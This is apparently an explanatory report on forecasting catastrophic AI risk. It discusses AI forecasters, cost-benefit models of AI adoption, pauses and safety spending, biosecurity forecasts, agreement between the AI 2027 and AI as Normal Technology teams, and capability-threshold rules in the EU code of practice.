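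Good Judgment also objects that models may be copying market prices, which is harder to answer. An earlier study by the institute found a correlation of 0.994 between one model's forecasts and the market prices it had been given. A system that copies a good market will be accurate, but it adds little to the information already in the market's prices, and no market has a proven record on human extinction.

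### A weekly estimate of catastrophic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute began using AI forecasters for such questions in September 2026. Every week, it asks four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI for the chance of various catastrophes and publishes the median in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The models do their own web searches and give a short explanation with each probability.

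The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the models' first published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. They are higher than those LEAP's experts gave for a similar question a few months earlier.

| AI catastrophe | Median of four AI models | Median LEAP expert |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
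| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models disagreed with one another by a factor of five. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

AIRO can produce many more forecasts than a human panel and update them quickly when the news changes. But the models' track records come from questions that resolved within months, so matching superforecasters on them does not show that 6% is a better estimate for 2050 than 2%. The models may also be repeating what people have written about AI risk, as Kauk suspected of other models. Web searches would make that easier, and a weekly change in the forecast might then reflect a new article about the risk rather than a change in the risk itself.

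Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks the harder problem is how to use the forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he argues that a single probability gives a decision maker little help, because people also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. AI could cheaply answer such follow-up questions, including the thousands of combinations of cruxes that McCaslin and colleagues could not put to human forecasters.

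### What nobody has tested yet

Those follow-up questions are mostly conditional forecasts, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists first among its open problems. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems had probably improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new test.

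Suppose Ruth and Karl's board wants a causal forecast. It asks an AI forecaster how likely a catastrophe is if the board delays a release, and how likely it is if the board does not. The board will probably delay if there has been an alarming incident, so a delay is also a sign of danger. The table is based on an assumed 50% chance of an incident.

| | Chance that the board delays | Risk with a delay | Risk without a delay |
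|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming incident | 90% | 4% | 8% |
| No incident | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

A delay halves the risk in both rows. But because most delays follow an incident, a perfectly accurate conditional forecast would give a risk of 3.65% if the board delays and 1.7% if it does not. A board that mistook this difference for the effect of delaying would conclude that delay raises the risk.

An AI forecaster could reduce this problem by making a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances, as the table does for incidents. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would require 1,024 forecasts. To find out whether such forecasts work, the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again to see what the decision caused. They can't do this with a real government, and success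 in the game might not carry over to real decisions.

Alexander's third problem is whether AI can forecast AI progress. Human and AI forecasters have both underestimated this progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Alexander notes that some experts do not think such misses show a special problem with forecasting AI.

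### From faster progress to greater danger

The sceptics' low estimates for this century depend partly on expecting slow progress, so these misses weaken their case. In 2023 their median estimate of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI, defined broadly enough to include mass misery, was 7.6% before 2100 and 12% in the century after that. If faster progress moved all of the later risk into this century, the chance before 2100 would be about 20%, much closer to the concerned group's 35%. This sum is rough because it assumes that faster progress changes only the timing of the risk, when it could also increase the risk by leaving less time for safety research.

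But the sceptics also have reasons besides slow progress for thinking a catastrophe unlikely. They had said in advance that a success like the Navier–Stokes solution would hardly change their estimates. Disagreement about the speed of progress also explains only part of the gap between the two sides. On the LEAP medians, someone who went from giving rapid progress a one-in-five chance to being certain of it would raise their estimated chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100 from 3.6% to 10%. That is a large change for a policymaker, but it is less than threefold, while published estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by more than a factor of a hundred.

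If skill at predicting AI benchmarks carries over to predicting extinction, short-term results should affect how much a reader trusts each group's estimate of extinction risk. A reader in 2022 who trusted the tournament's experts and superforecasters equally would have averaged their estimates of 3% and 0.38% to get 1.7%. The experts gave each of the four AI results in the first table two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, raising the reader's estimate to nearly 3%. But the same improvement in language models probably caused several of the results, so together they may be worth little more than one observation, which would give odds of about 3 to 1 and an estimate of 2.3%. The estimate can't exceed the experts' 3%, because this method only changes how much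 weight each group gets.

Some of the evidence since 2022 supports the sceptics, who had argued that people might be slow to put powerful AI to use. Economic growth and employment have so far changed little, even though AI's abilities have jumped. Mayland compares these abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to deal with regulations and physical limits. He expected driverless cars to provide only 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. But AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work have grown faster than most forecasters predicted.

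Worried forecasters can't rely too heavily on their records either. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people predicted AI's abilities well by taking steady trends on graphs seriously, but that this method does not work for politics. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents that can carry out tasks, and was roughly right about how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. But it also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems, which did not happen as described. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he co-wrote, has been roughly right about technology so far, but it wrongly predicted that China would have centralised its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

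Two scenarios with the same lead author are a small sample, but Nardo's point still matters because the chance of a catastrophe depends on how governments and the public respond as well as on what AI can do. Two of the most important questions about AI risk are now whether the United States and China will race or negotiate, and how people will react to a serious accident. Nobody can answer them by extrapolating past trends.

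A record of forecasts about harm and politics would be more relevant than one about benchmarks. LEAP has started to collect forecasts of cybercrime losses and government restrictions, but several years may pass before anyone can score them.

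## Do cost-benefit results depend more on evidence or on values?

Even perfect forecasts would not settle how Ruth and Karl's board should vote, because its members might still disagree about how much risk the benefits justify. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this choice. A reader can change one assumption at a time to see whether a model's recommendation depends on a fact or on a value.

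### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In the simplest version, consumption per person grows by 10% for each year that the AI runs, and each year also carries a small chance of extinction. Society should run the AI for another year if

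growth in consumption > chance of extinction × value of a year of life

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should start. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and society should never start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of two.

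When to stop running the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and at a 1% annual risk of extinction they should stop once that year is worth ten times what they consume in a year. Under one common assumption, log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. The value of life then rises slowly, so society should run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a 33% risk of extinction. Under another common assumption, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk.

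### One forecast, opposite advice

In Jones's second model, society decides once. If it adopts AI, everyone may die immediately. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year for good instead of 2%. Society should adopt AI if

(1 − chance of extinction) × future well-being with AI > future well-being without AI

Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's. A person's well-being in a year is 6 + ln *c* with log utility, or 7 − 1/*c* if extra consumption loses value faster. Both formulas give 6 today, and death counts as zero. Well-being counts for 2% less each year, half because 1% of people die each year and half because people care less about the distant future.

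With the second formula, total future well-being is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325 without AI and 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 342 with it. The table applies a 10% chance of extinction to three cases.

| | Log utility | Income loses value faster | Income loses value faster, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future well-being without AI | 350 | 325 | 325 |
| Future well-being with AI, if people survive | 550 | 342 | 458 |
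| The same, multiplied by 90% | 495 | 308 | 412 |
| Advice | Adopt | Do not adopt | Adopt |
| Highest acceptable risk | 36% | 4.9% | 29% |

The first two cases use the same forecasts of risk, growth and lifespan and differ only in the value of extra income, but they lead to opposite advice. The third case keeps the values of the second but changes the lifespan forecast, and the advice reverses again. Longer lives make such a difference because their value does not shrink as people get richer.

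In the second case, even infinite wealth would raise the highest acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Well-being can never rise above 7 when income loses value this quickly, and ordinary growth would bring people closer to 7 anyway. With log utility, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

How much values matter depends on the size of the risk. For AI that raises growth to 10%, Jones's highest acceptable risk ranges from 1.9% to 57%, depending on the value of income and on whether people live longer. The sceptics' 2023 forecast of 0.1% is below that whole range, so adopting AI would be acceptable to them under any of these assumptions. At the concerned group's 25%, adopting AI is acceptable in the first and third cases above but not in the second, so the forecast alone doesn't determine the decision. The comparison is rough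 because the two groups' forecasts cover the whole period to 2100, while Jones's limits apply to one immediate gamble.

### How much should a country spend on safety?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that people will build AI in any case and examines what share of its income a country should spend on making it safer. The paper starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

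The rule for the best level of spending is

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. The remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 times a year's consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1% risk, the rule gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

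In a fuller version, spending becomes less effective as it grows. This version assumes a 1% risk within ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the rest. With these inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of income every year for the decade. Because all the inputs are guesses, Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn values.

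| Range of risks and people counted | Average best share of income | Simulations in which the best share is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0% to 2%, only people now alive | 8.1% | 33.1% |
| The same risk, plus one future generation | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Risk of 0% to 10%, only people now alive | 20.7% | 12.8% |

Changing a value (second row) has about as large an effect as changing a forecast (third row). In a third of the simulations in the first row, spending nothing is best, mostly because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

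Values can also decide whether to spend at all. If the risk is 0.1% and the other inputs of the fuller version stay the same, a country that counts only living people should spend nothing. If it also counts one future generation as large as the present population, it should spend about 5% of its income.

In Jones's simulations, safety spending may achieve nothing, but it never increases the danger. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) worried about what would happen if a government spent $100 billion a year on AI safety, since many people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of making it worse.

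### When only people now alive count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if the only aim is to benefit people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. An immediate launch would then raise life expectancy if

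(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%.

That figure depends heavily on how much medicine could extend people's lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If it added 10, which is the gap between LEAP's median forecasts of US life expectancy with rapid and slow progress, the highest acceptable risk would be 20%.

Society could also wait while researchers make AI safer. A person's expected remaining years are then

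years lived before the launch + chance of living until the launch × chance that the launch goes well × 1,400

Each year of waiting to launch superintelligence improves the chance that the launch goes well, but about 2.5% of people die that year. Suppose an immediate launch carries a 20% risk and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first four delays below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

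| What counts | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive | 8 months |
| The same, but each year counts 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years |
| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | None |
| The same, and extra years lose value as lives get longer | 1.1 years |
| Only whether humanity survives, if other causes carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year | 29 years |

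The last row applies the same forecasts to a goal that Bostrom leaves for later work. Someone with this goal should wait as long as another year of research would lower the risk from AI by more than the risk that other causes add in that year. At these rates, they should stop waiting when the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9%. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed the two risks in a similar way and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

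Facts matter just as much for the people in the first row. If the initial risk were 5%, they should launch at once, and if it were 50%, they should wait 9.4 years. If the risk were 50% and safety research made no progress, the answer would depend on patience. People who value every year equally should launch immediately, while people who discount the future by 3% a year should never launch.

Bostrom does not use these models to recommend any policy. The paper's closest thing to practical advice is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, because researchers would probably make the fastest progress on safety once they had the finished system to study. In most versions of the model that assume this, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

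In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances, even though he is 58 and might himself gain from an early launch. His disagreement with the paper is partly about facts, since he thinks AI could kill him before he turns 65.

Models like these can also give wrong results because of coding errors, which have nothing to do with facts or values. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's first paper to cover pauses. Nine months later, he reported that an error in his code had kept the model from finding the best choice overall, and that the corrected version did favour a pause in some cases.

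### When nobody knows how well safety research works

The best delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a government can promise without knowing it. One promise is a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in any month. The other is that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival country does not take the lead. In the model,

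monthly risk = (risk from the current AI + risk from moving to a stronger one) × share of risk that safety research has not removed

Gan takes most of the numbers from an example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In this example, developers working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. Strict safety rules would reduce it to about 40%, and Gan uses this judgement to estimate how productive safety research is.

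Without any safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If they used all of a company's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, and they would need at least 17.2 months. The government can allow 30 months, the original 18 plus a year of delay. If research were less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, the work would take more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

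One policy keeps both if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then develops AI on its original schedule, one year late. Computing power keeps growing during that year, so the company can match its original pace with a quarter of the share of its computing power it would have needed, and can use the rest for safety. At that minimum productivity, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

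Gan does not say how much risk those services are worth, so a government would have to judge that. The choice is easy if the policy lowers the risk from 75% to 8%. But if the risk at full speed were only 5%, the same policy would lower it to about 0.3%, with the same effect on customers. People who agreed on every number could then more easily disagree about whether the policy was worthwhile.

Some decisions do not depend on the disputed forecast. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a company can take computing power for extra safety research either from its customers or from its work on stronger AI. Which source is the smaller sacrifice depends mainly on how much computing power customers could use once development is finished. Taking it from customers lowers a 75% risk to 51%, or a 25% risk to 14%, and the point at which the other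 source becomes the smaller sacrifice is the same in both cases. A board could therefore agree on which source to use even if its members' risk estimates differed threefold.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator that limits how fast a company may scale up a technology and adjusts the limit as new information arrives. The paper proves that such a limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across many possibilities for what the company knows and wants. The regulator still has to decide how bad each outcome would be.

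### The price of a pause

In a public debate in June 2026 about what a pause in AI development would cost, the AI policy researcher Séb Krier argued against pausing and cited the economist Matt Clancy's estimate of the value of slightly faster growth. The podcast host Rob Wiblin objected that this counted the long-run benefits of growth but not its long-run costs, which led to an exchange with Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize.

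The estimate itself is not about AI. Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, supposes that income per person in the United States grows by 2.1% in one year instead of the usual 2%, and then returns to 2%. The calculation has two parts:

1. Income per person is about $90,000, so the extra 0.1% is worth $90 a year. The gain lasts because later growth starts from a higher level. If 340 million Americans each receive $90 a year for 25 years, the total is $765 billion.
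2. Life expectancy has usually risen by about 0.1 years every year. If progress is 5% faster, people gain another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. At $282,000 for a year of life, that is worth $479 billion.

Together these come to about $1.2 trillion. A pause that slowed progress by the same amount for a year would cost about as much.

The same prices can show how much a pause would have to improve safety to justify its cost. An average American has about 40 years left to live, worth $11.3 million at $282,000 a year. The lives of all 340 million Americans are therefore worth about $3,800 trillion. The table compares the cost of a one-year pause with this figure and, like Clancy's rough calculation, counts only Americans who are alive now.

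| Effect of the pause on one year's growth | Cost | Fall in extinction risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% instead of 2% | $1.2 trillion | 0.03 percentage points |
| None instead of 2% | $25 trillion | 0.65 percentage points |
| 2% instead of 10% | $100 trillion | 2.6 percentage points |

A trillion dollars is a large cost for a pause, but it is small compared with the value of everyone's lives. In the first row, even someone who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% should support the pause if it would remove a third of that risk. In the other two rows, the pause costs more than it would be worth to eliminate that 0.1% risk entirely. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how much growth AI will add.

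Clancy also built a more detailed model that includes people not yet born, and it gives the same $1.2 trillion. Wiblin objects that if the benefits of growth to those people count, then for consistency the loss of their lives in a catastrophe should count too. Adding one future generation of the same size, with 80 years of life each, would triple the value at stake. The pause in the first row would then need to lower the risk by only 0.01 percentage points.

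The estimate also assumes that the economy never recovers the growth lost during a pause. If companies kept improving chips and methods during the pause, the economy might catch up afterwards, which would reduce the loss. But Bostrom warns that AI might then advance so suddenly that it would be more dangerous than if development had never stopped.

### Which cruxes can evidence settle?

Whether a delay lowers the risk is a question of fact, though a difficult one. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less careful countries, or an exemption for national security might shift the work to the armed forces. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse a later pause when it was needed. Some evidence could arrive before anyone has to decide. Researchers could record how quickly extra months of work fix known safety problems, and governments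 could track how far behind their rivals are. How other countries would respond to a pause may stay unclear until somebody tries one.

Economic statistics will gradually show how much AI speeds up growth. Current assumptions differ widely, since Jones considers 8 extra percentage points a year and Clancy's estimate concerns a tenth of a point. Evidence about lifespans will take longer. Trials can show whether a drug slows ageing, but nobody could confirm a life expectancy of 1,400 years in time to inform a decision.

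How quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer is partly a question of fact. Economists can study what risks people take for money, and they infer the value of a life partly from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. But these choices involve modest sums, and nobody has had to choose between a 55-fold rise in income and a chance of extinction. A government would also have to decide whose attitude to risk to follow.

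No evidence can show how much weight future people deserve. Giving them more weight can favour either caution or risk-taking, depending on the benefits AI brings. In one of Jones's examples, AI makes people infinitely rich but does not lengthen their lives, and extra income quickly loses value as people get richer. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when the future counts for more, and approaches zero as the discount on the future disappears. Even the sceptics' figure of 0.1% would then be above the limit. If AI also halves the death rate, counting the future more raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

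How much risk some people may impose on others is also a question of values. In both Jones's and Bostrom's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of humanity, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people see a difference between the two, and that this could justify accepting less risk.

Averages also hide conflicts between people alive today. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, except that nobody could opt out of the launch. Old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch, while young and healthy people can wait longer for a safer one. Income divides people too. In Jones's first model, if the risk is 2% a year and the value of extra income falls quickly as people get richer, an American with average consumption should refuse to run the AI. Someone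 who consumes half as much should want to run it, because a year of life is worth only 2.5 times their annual consumption to them.

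## Has the practice changed decisions?

People may never agree on how much risk AI's benefits justify, but they can agree on a precaution whose burden is small compared with the harm it prevents. Forecasters have tried to identify such precautions against the risk that AI might help someone cause an epidemic.

### AI and the risk of an epidemic

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, reports estimates from 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again supposing that AI had gained each of thirteen abilities, and in some cases that safeguards were also in place.

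| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about solving problems in the laboratory | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do work that now takes a trained virologist | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies protect their models against misuse and the law requires sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

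If these figures are right, the safeguards would remove nearly 90% of the risk that AI adds. An official who reads the figures learns which test results to watch for and how to respond.

The official also needs to know how much harm the safeguards would prevent to decide whether they are worth their cost. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates this for attacks by a lone individual. If AI made it much easier for science graduates to make a dangerous pathogen and plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, a loss of about $100 billion. Safeguards that removed nine-tenths of the added risk would be worth $90 billion a year, or $9 billion if the estimate were ten times too high. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, though all were very uncertain.

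The forecasts also changed what the researchers measured. The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that they compared AI with real teams of virologists after seeing how much the experts' estimates depended on the virology test. The median participant had expected AI to match the best team after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A government that had planned its safeguards around the forecast would have been about five years late.

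### What a laboratory trial added

A good score on a written test may not mean that AI helps people much in a real laboratory. In a trial run by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. Some, chosen at random, could use language models as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the results with the predictions of 77 people in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

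| | Completed all three tasks with the internet only | Completed all three tasks with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two results was small enough to be due to chance. Forecasters had therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on the test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

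These results are awkward for anyone who relies on conditional forecasts. The experts in the first study had put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had already done so when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group, but that group's median estimate was 0.3%, even though the survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Because the participants differed, this does not prove that anyone failed to react as they had predicted. But a policymaker who had raised the official estimate to 1.5% when the test result came in would have had a figure five times the second group's median.

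After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. If a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would rise to 0.7%, so repeating the trial with newer models could give governments a useful warning.

### Why the two groups agreed

In the July 2025 study, superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts', whereas in the 2022 tournament the two groups' medians for extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. Nobody has tested why, but the question about 2028 is easier in several ways. Forecasters can look at past epidemics and laboratory accidents, they do not have to judge whether an AI would seek power, and they will soon find out whether they were right.

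The nearer date and the smaller disaster probably explain the agreement better than the subject does. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament generally gave lower probabilities than experts for catastrophe and extinction caused by pathogens.

Similar medians can also hide large differences between individuals. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of participants put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a gap of at least 200-fold. The range became much narrower once they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. In 2023, eight weeks of argument had not brought the sceptics and the concerned group much closer together. The trial's results may explain the difference, but participants saw them together with the other forecasts, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

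### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on the future

Both sides in a public dispute about AI's future can rarely wait for a trial to settle it. In 2025 the best-known dispute was between two teams. *AI 2027* describes a world in which AI automates its own development and superintelligence follows within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. They also object to governments using risk probabilities.

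dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a debate on 6 May 2025 between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kapoor thought that companies would take decades to reorganise around AI and that people would have lasting work checking what it does. Lifland found a slow future plausible but a fast one much more likely, and expected AI to take over the checking too. But both wanted developers to reveal more about what their models can do, and governments to prepare for shocks such as sudden job losses.

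Two months later, members of both teams went to a workshop at CSET, where they spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the next few years and were surprised not to find one. Nicholas Carlini, who was also there, then brought the teams together to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which appeared in November 2025. Both teams thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029. They agreed that AI that could do virtually everything the best humans can would probably not arrive before 2029. Their longer-term forecasts differ. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates between 2030 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

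The two teams nevertheless support many of the same policies:

- Fund research on alignment, but also develop ways to control AI systems that turn out to be misaligned.
- Keep today's AI from running critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres on its own.
- Make leading developers disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors check their systems, and protect whistleblowers.
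- Build up technical expertise in government.
- Help useful AI products spread through the economy.
- Watch for any company that uses AI to improve AI very quickly in secret.

People can agree on policies such as audits without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe, because a policy is worthwhile whenever the risk is above some minimum, and that minimum is low for a cheap policy. Suppose audits cost $100 million and would lower the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. If a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, as Ruth and Karl expect, the audits are worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk above 0.05%. Ruth (3.2%), Karl (0.95%) and even a sceptic at 0.1% should therefore support them. Ruth and Karl disagree about the delay because its minimum, 2.7%, lies between their estimates.

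CFG's *AI Preparedness: Robust Policy Options for Europe* describes five futures, including an arms race between the United States and China and a period of international cooperation, and picks twenty policies that do well in all of them. Policymakers can use the list without deciding how likely each future is. But this method will tend to leave out a policy that is essential in one future and wasteful in the other four.

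The joint statement has the same limitation, since it does not propose a pause or say how much to spend on safety. The teams still disagree about some priorities. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, rejects the idea that governments can put "speculative" risks in a separate category and give them less attention. It also denies that controlling AI will be enough if nobody solves alignment.

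A forecast that both sides share can also be wrong. The two teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Ten months after they published this forecast, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematics is arguably not science, but few people would have relied on that distinction in 2025.

The failure to find a near-term crux is also a problem for the practice, because the next few years may not show which team is right. CSET's report on the workshop, published in January 2026, warns that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data on automating that research may not settle their disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand the other. CSET still recommends preparing now and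 collecting better data from companies. The two teams said they were working on measurements that would show early on which of their expected futures was arriving. These would be double cruxes if both teams said in advance which results would change their minds.

### Rules that wait for a test result

A government or company can also decide now what it will do if a certain capability appears. People who disagree about whether it will appear can still agree on the response. Ruth and Karl, for instance, could both accept a rule that delays the release if a study shows that disasters usually come without warning, and allows it otherwise. They expect different results from the study, but once they knew the result, both would want the decision the rule requires.

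AI companies have adopted rules of this kind for biological and other weapons. *AI and Biological Risk: Forecasting Key Capability Thresholds* summarises the two levels that OpenAI and Anthropic use. At the lower level, AI can substantially help novices, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain dangerous weapons. At the higher level, it can substantially help experts develop new kinds of threat. Reaching either level calls for stronger safeguards, regardless of anyone's estimate of the chance of doom.

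Such rules work only if the safeguards are ready in time, so a company also needs to forecast when it will reach the next level. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires such forecasts. Under Measure 1.1, companies that sign must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest "risk tier" any of their models has reached. They define the tiers themselves, mainly by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond their current model. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and combined forecasts. Companies must also explain their assumptions and uncertainty.

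Other measures connect these forecasts to decisions. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of each harm and may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and reassess the risk, and if necessary withhold the model or withdraw it from the market. They must also leave a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the accuracy of similar past assessments. AI reached the level in the virology forecasts about five years earlier than forecast, so a company that took those forecasts seriously should leave a generous margin.

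The code is less strict about precision. A company may describe a risk as "moderate" instead of giving a number, even though Friedman and colleagues found that this loses accuracy. Measure 1.1 does not limit how wide a range of dates can be or require anyone to score the estimates afterwards. The EU's AI Office could score them, because companies must give it their complete safety frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has a section for these timelines, so the estimates could at least follow a common format.

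Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

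Competition may weaken these commitments. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports on a July 2026 meeting about clauses that let a developer change its safety approach if a rival releases a capable but possibly unsafe model. The AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A forecast of when a company will reach a dangerous capability level is of limited use if the company can relax its response because a competitor reached that level first.

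### Is forecasting research worth its cost?

The EU's code gives forecasts a place in the rules, but it doesn't show that forecasting research has improved anyone's decisions. A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, argues that forecasting is a game its players mistake for useful work, and that donors in that movement have spent nearly $100 million on it with no tangible results. Its author, who once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold, compares this with charities that can point to about 200,000 lives saved from malaria or hundreds of millions of hens out of cages. The essay also argues that if forecasts were so useful, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, whereas much of the money has gone to platforms and tools.

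Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in *Comment on "forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it"* that the institute has informed AI companies' policies on when to strengthen safeguards, advised senior US national security officials, and contributed to research at US and British agencies. He cannot share most of the details. The public evidence consists mainly of presentations to agencies and citations in newspapers and reports for policymakers. It shows that people have noticed the research, but not that they acted differently because of it.

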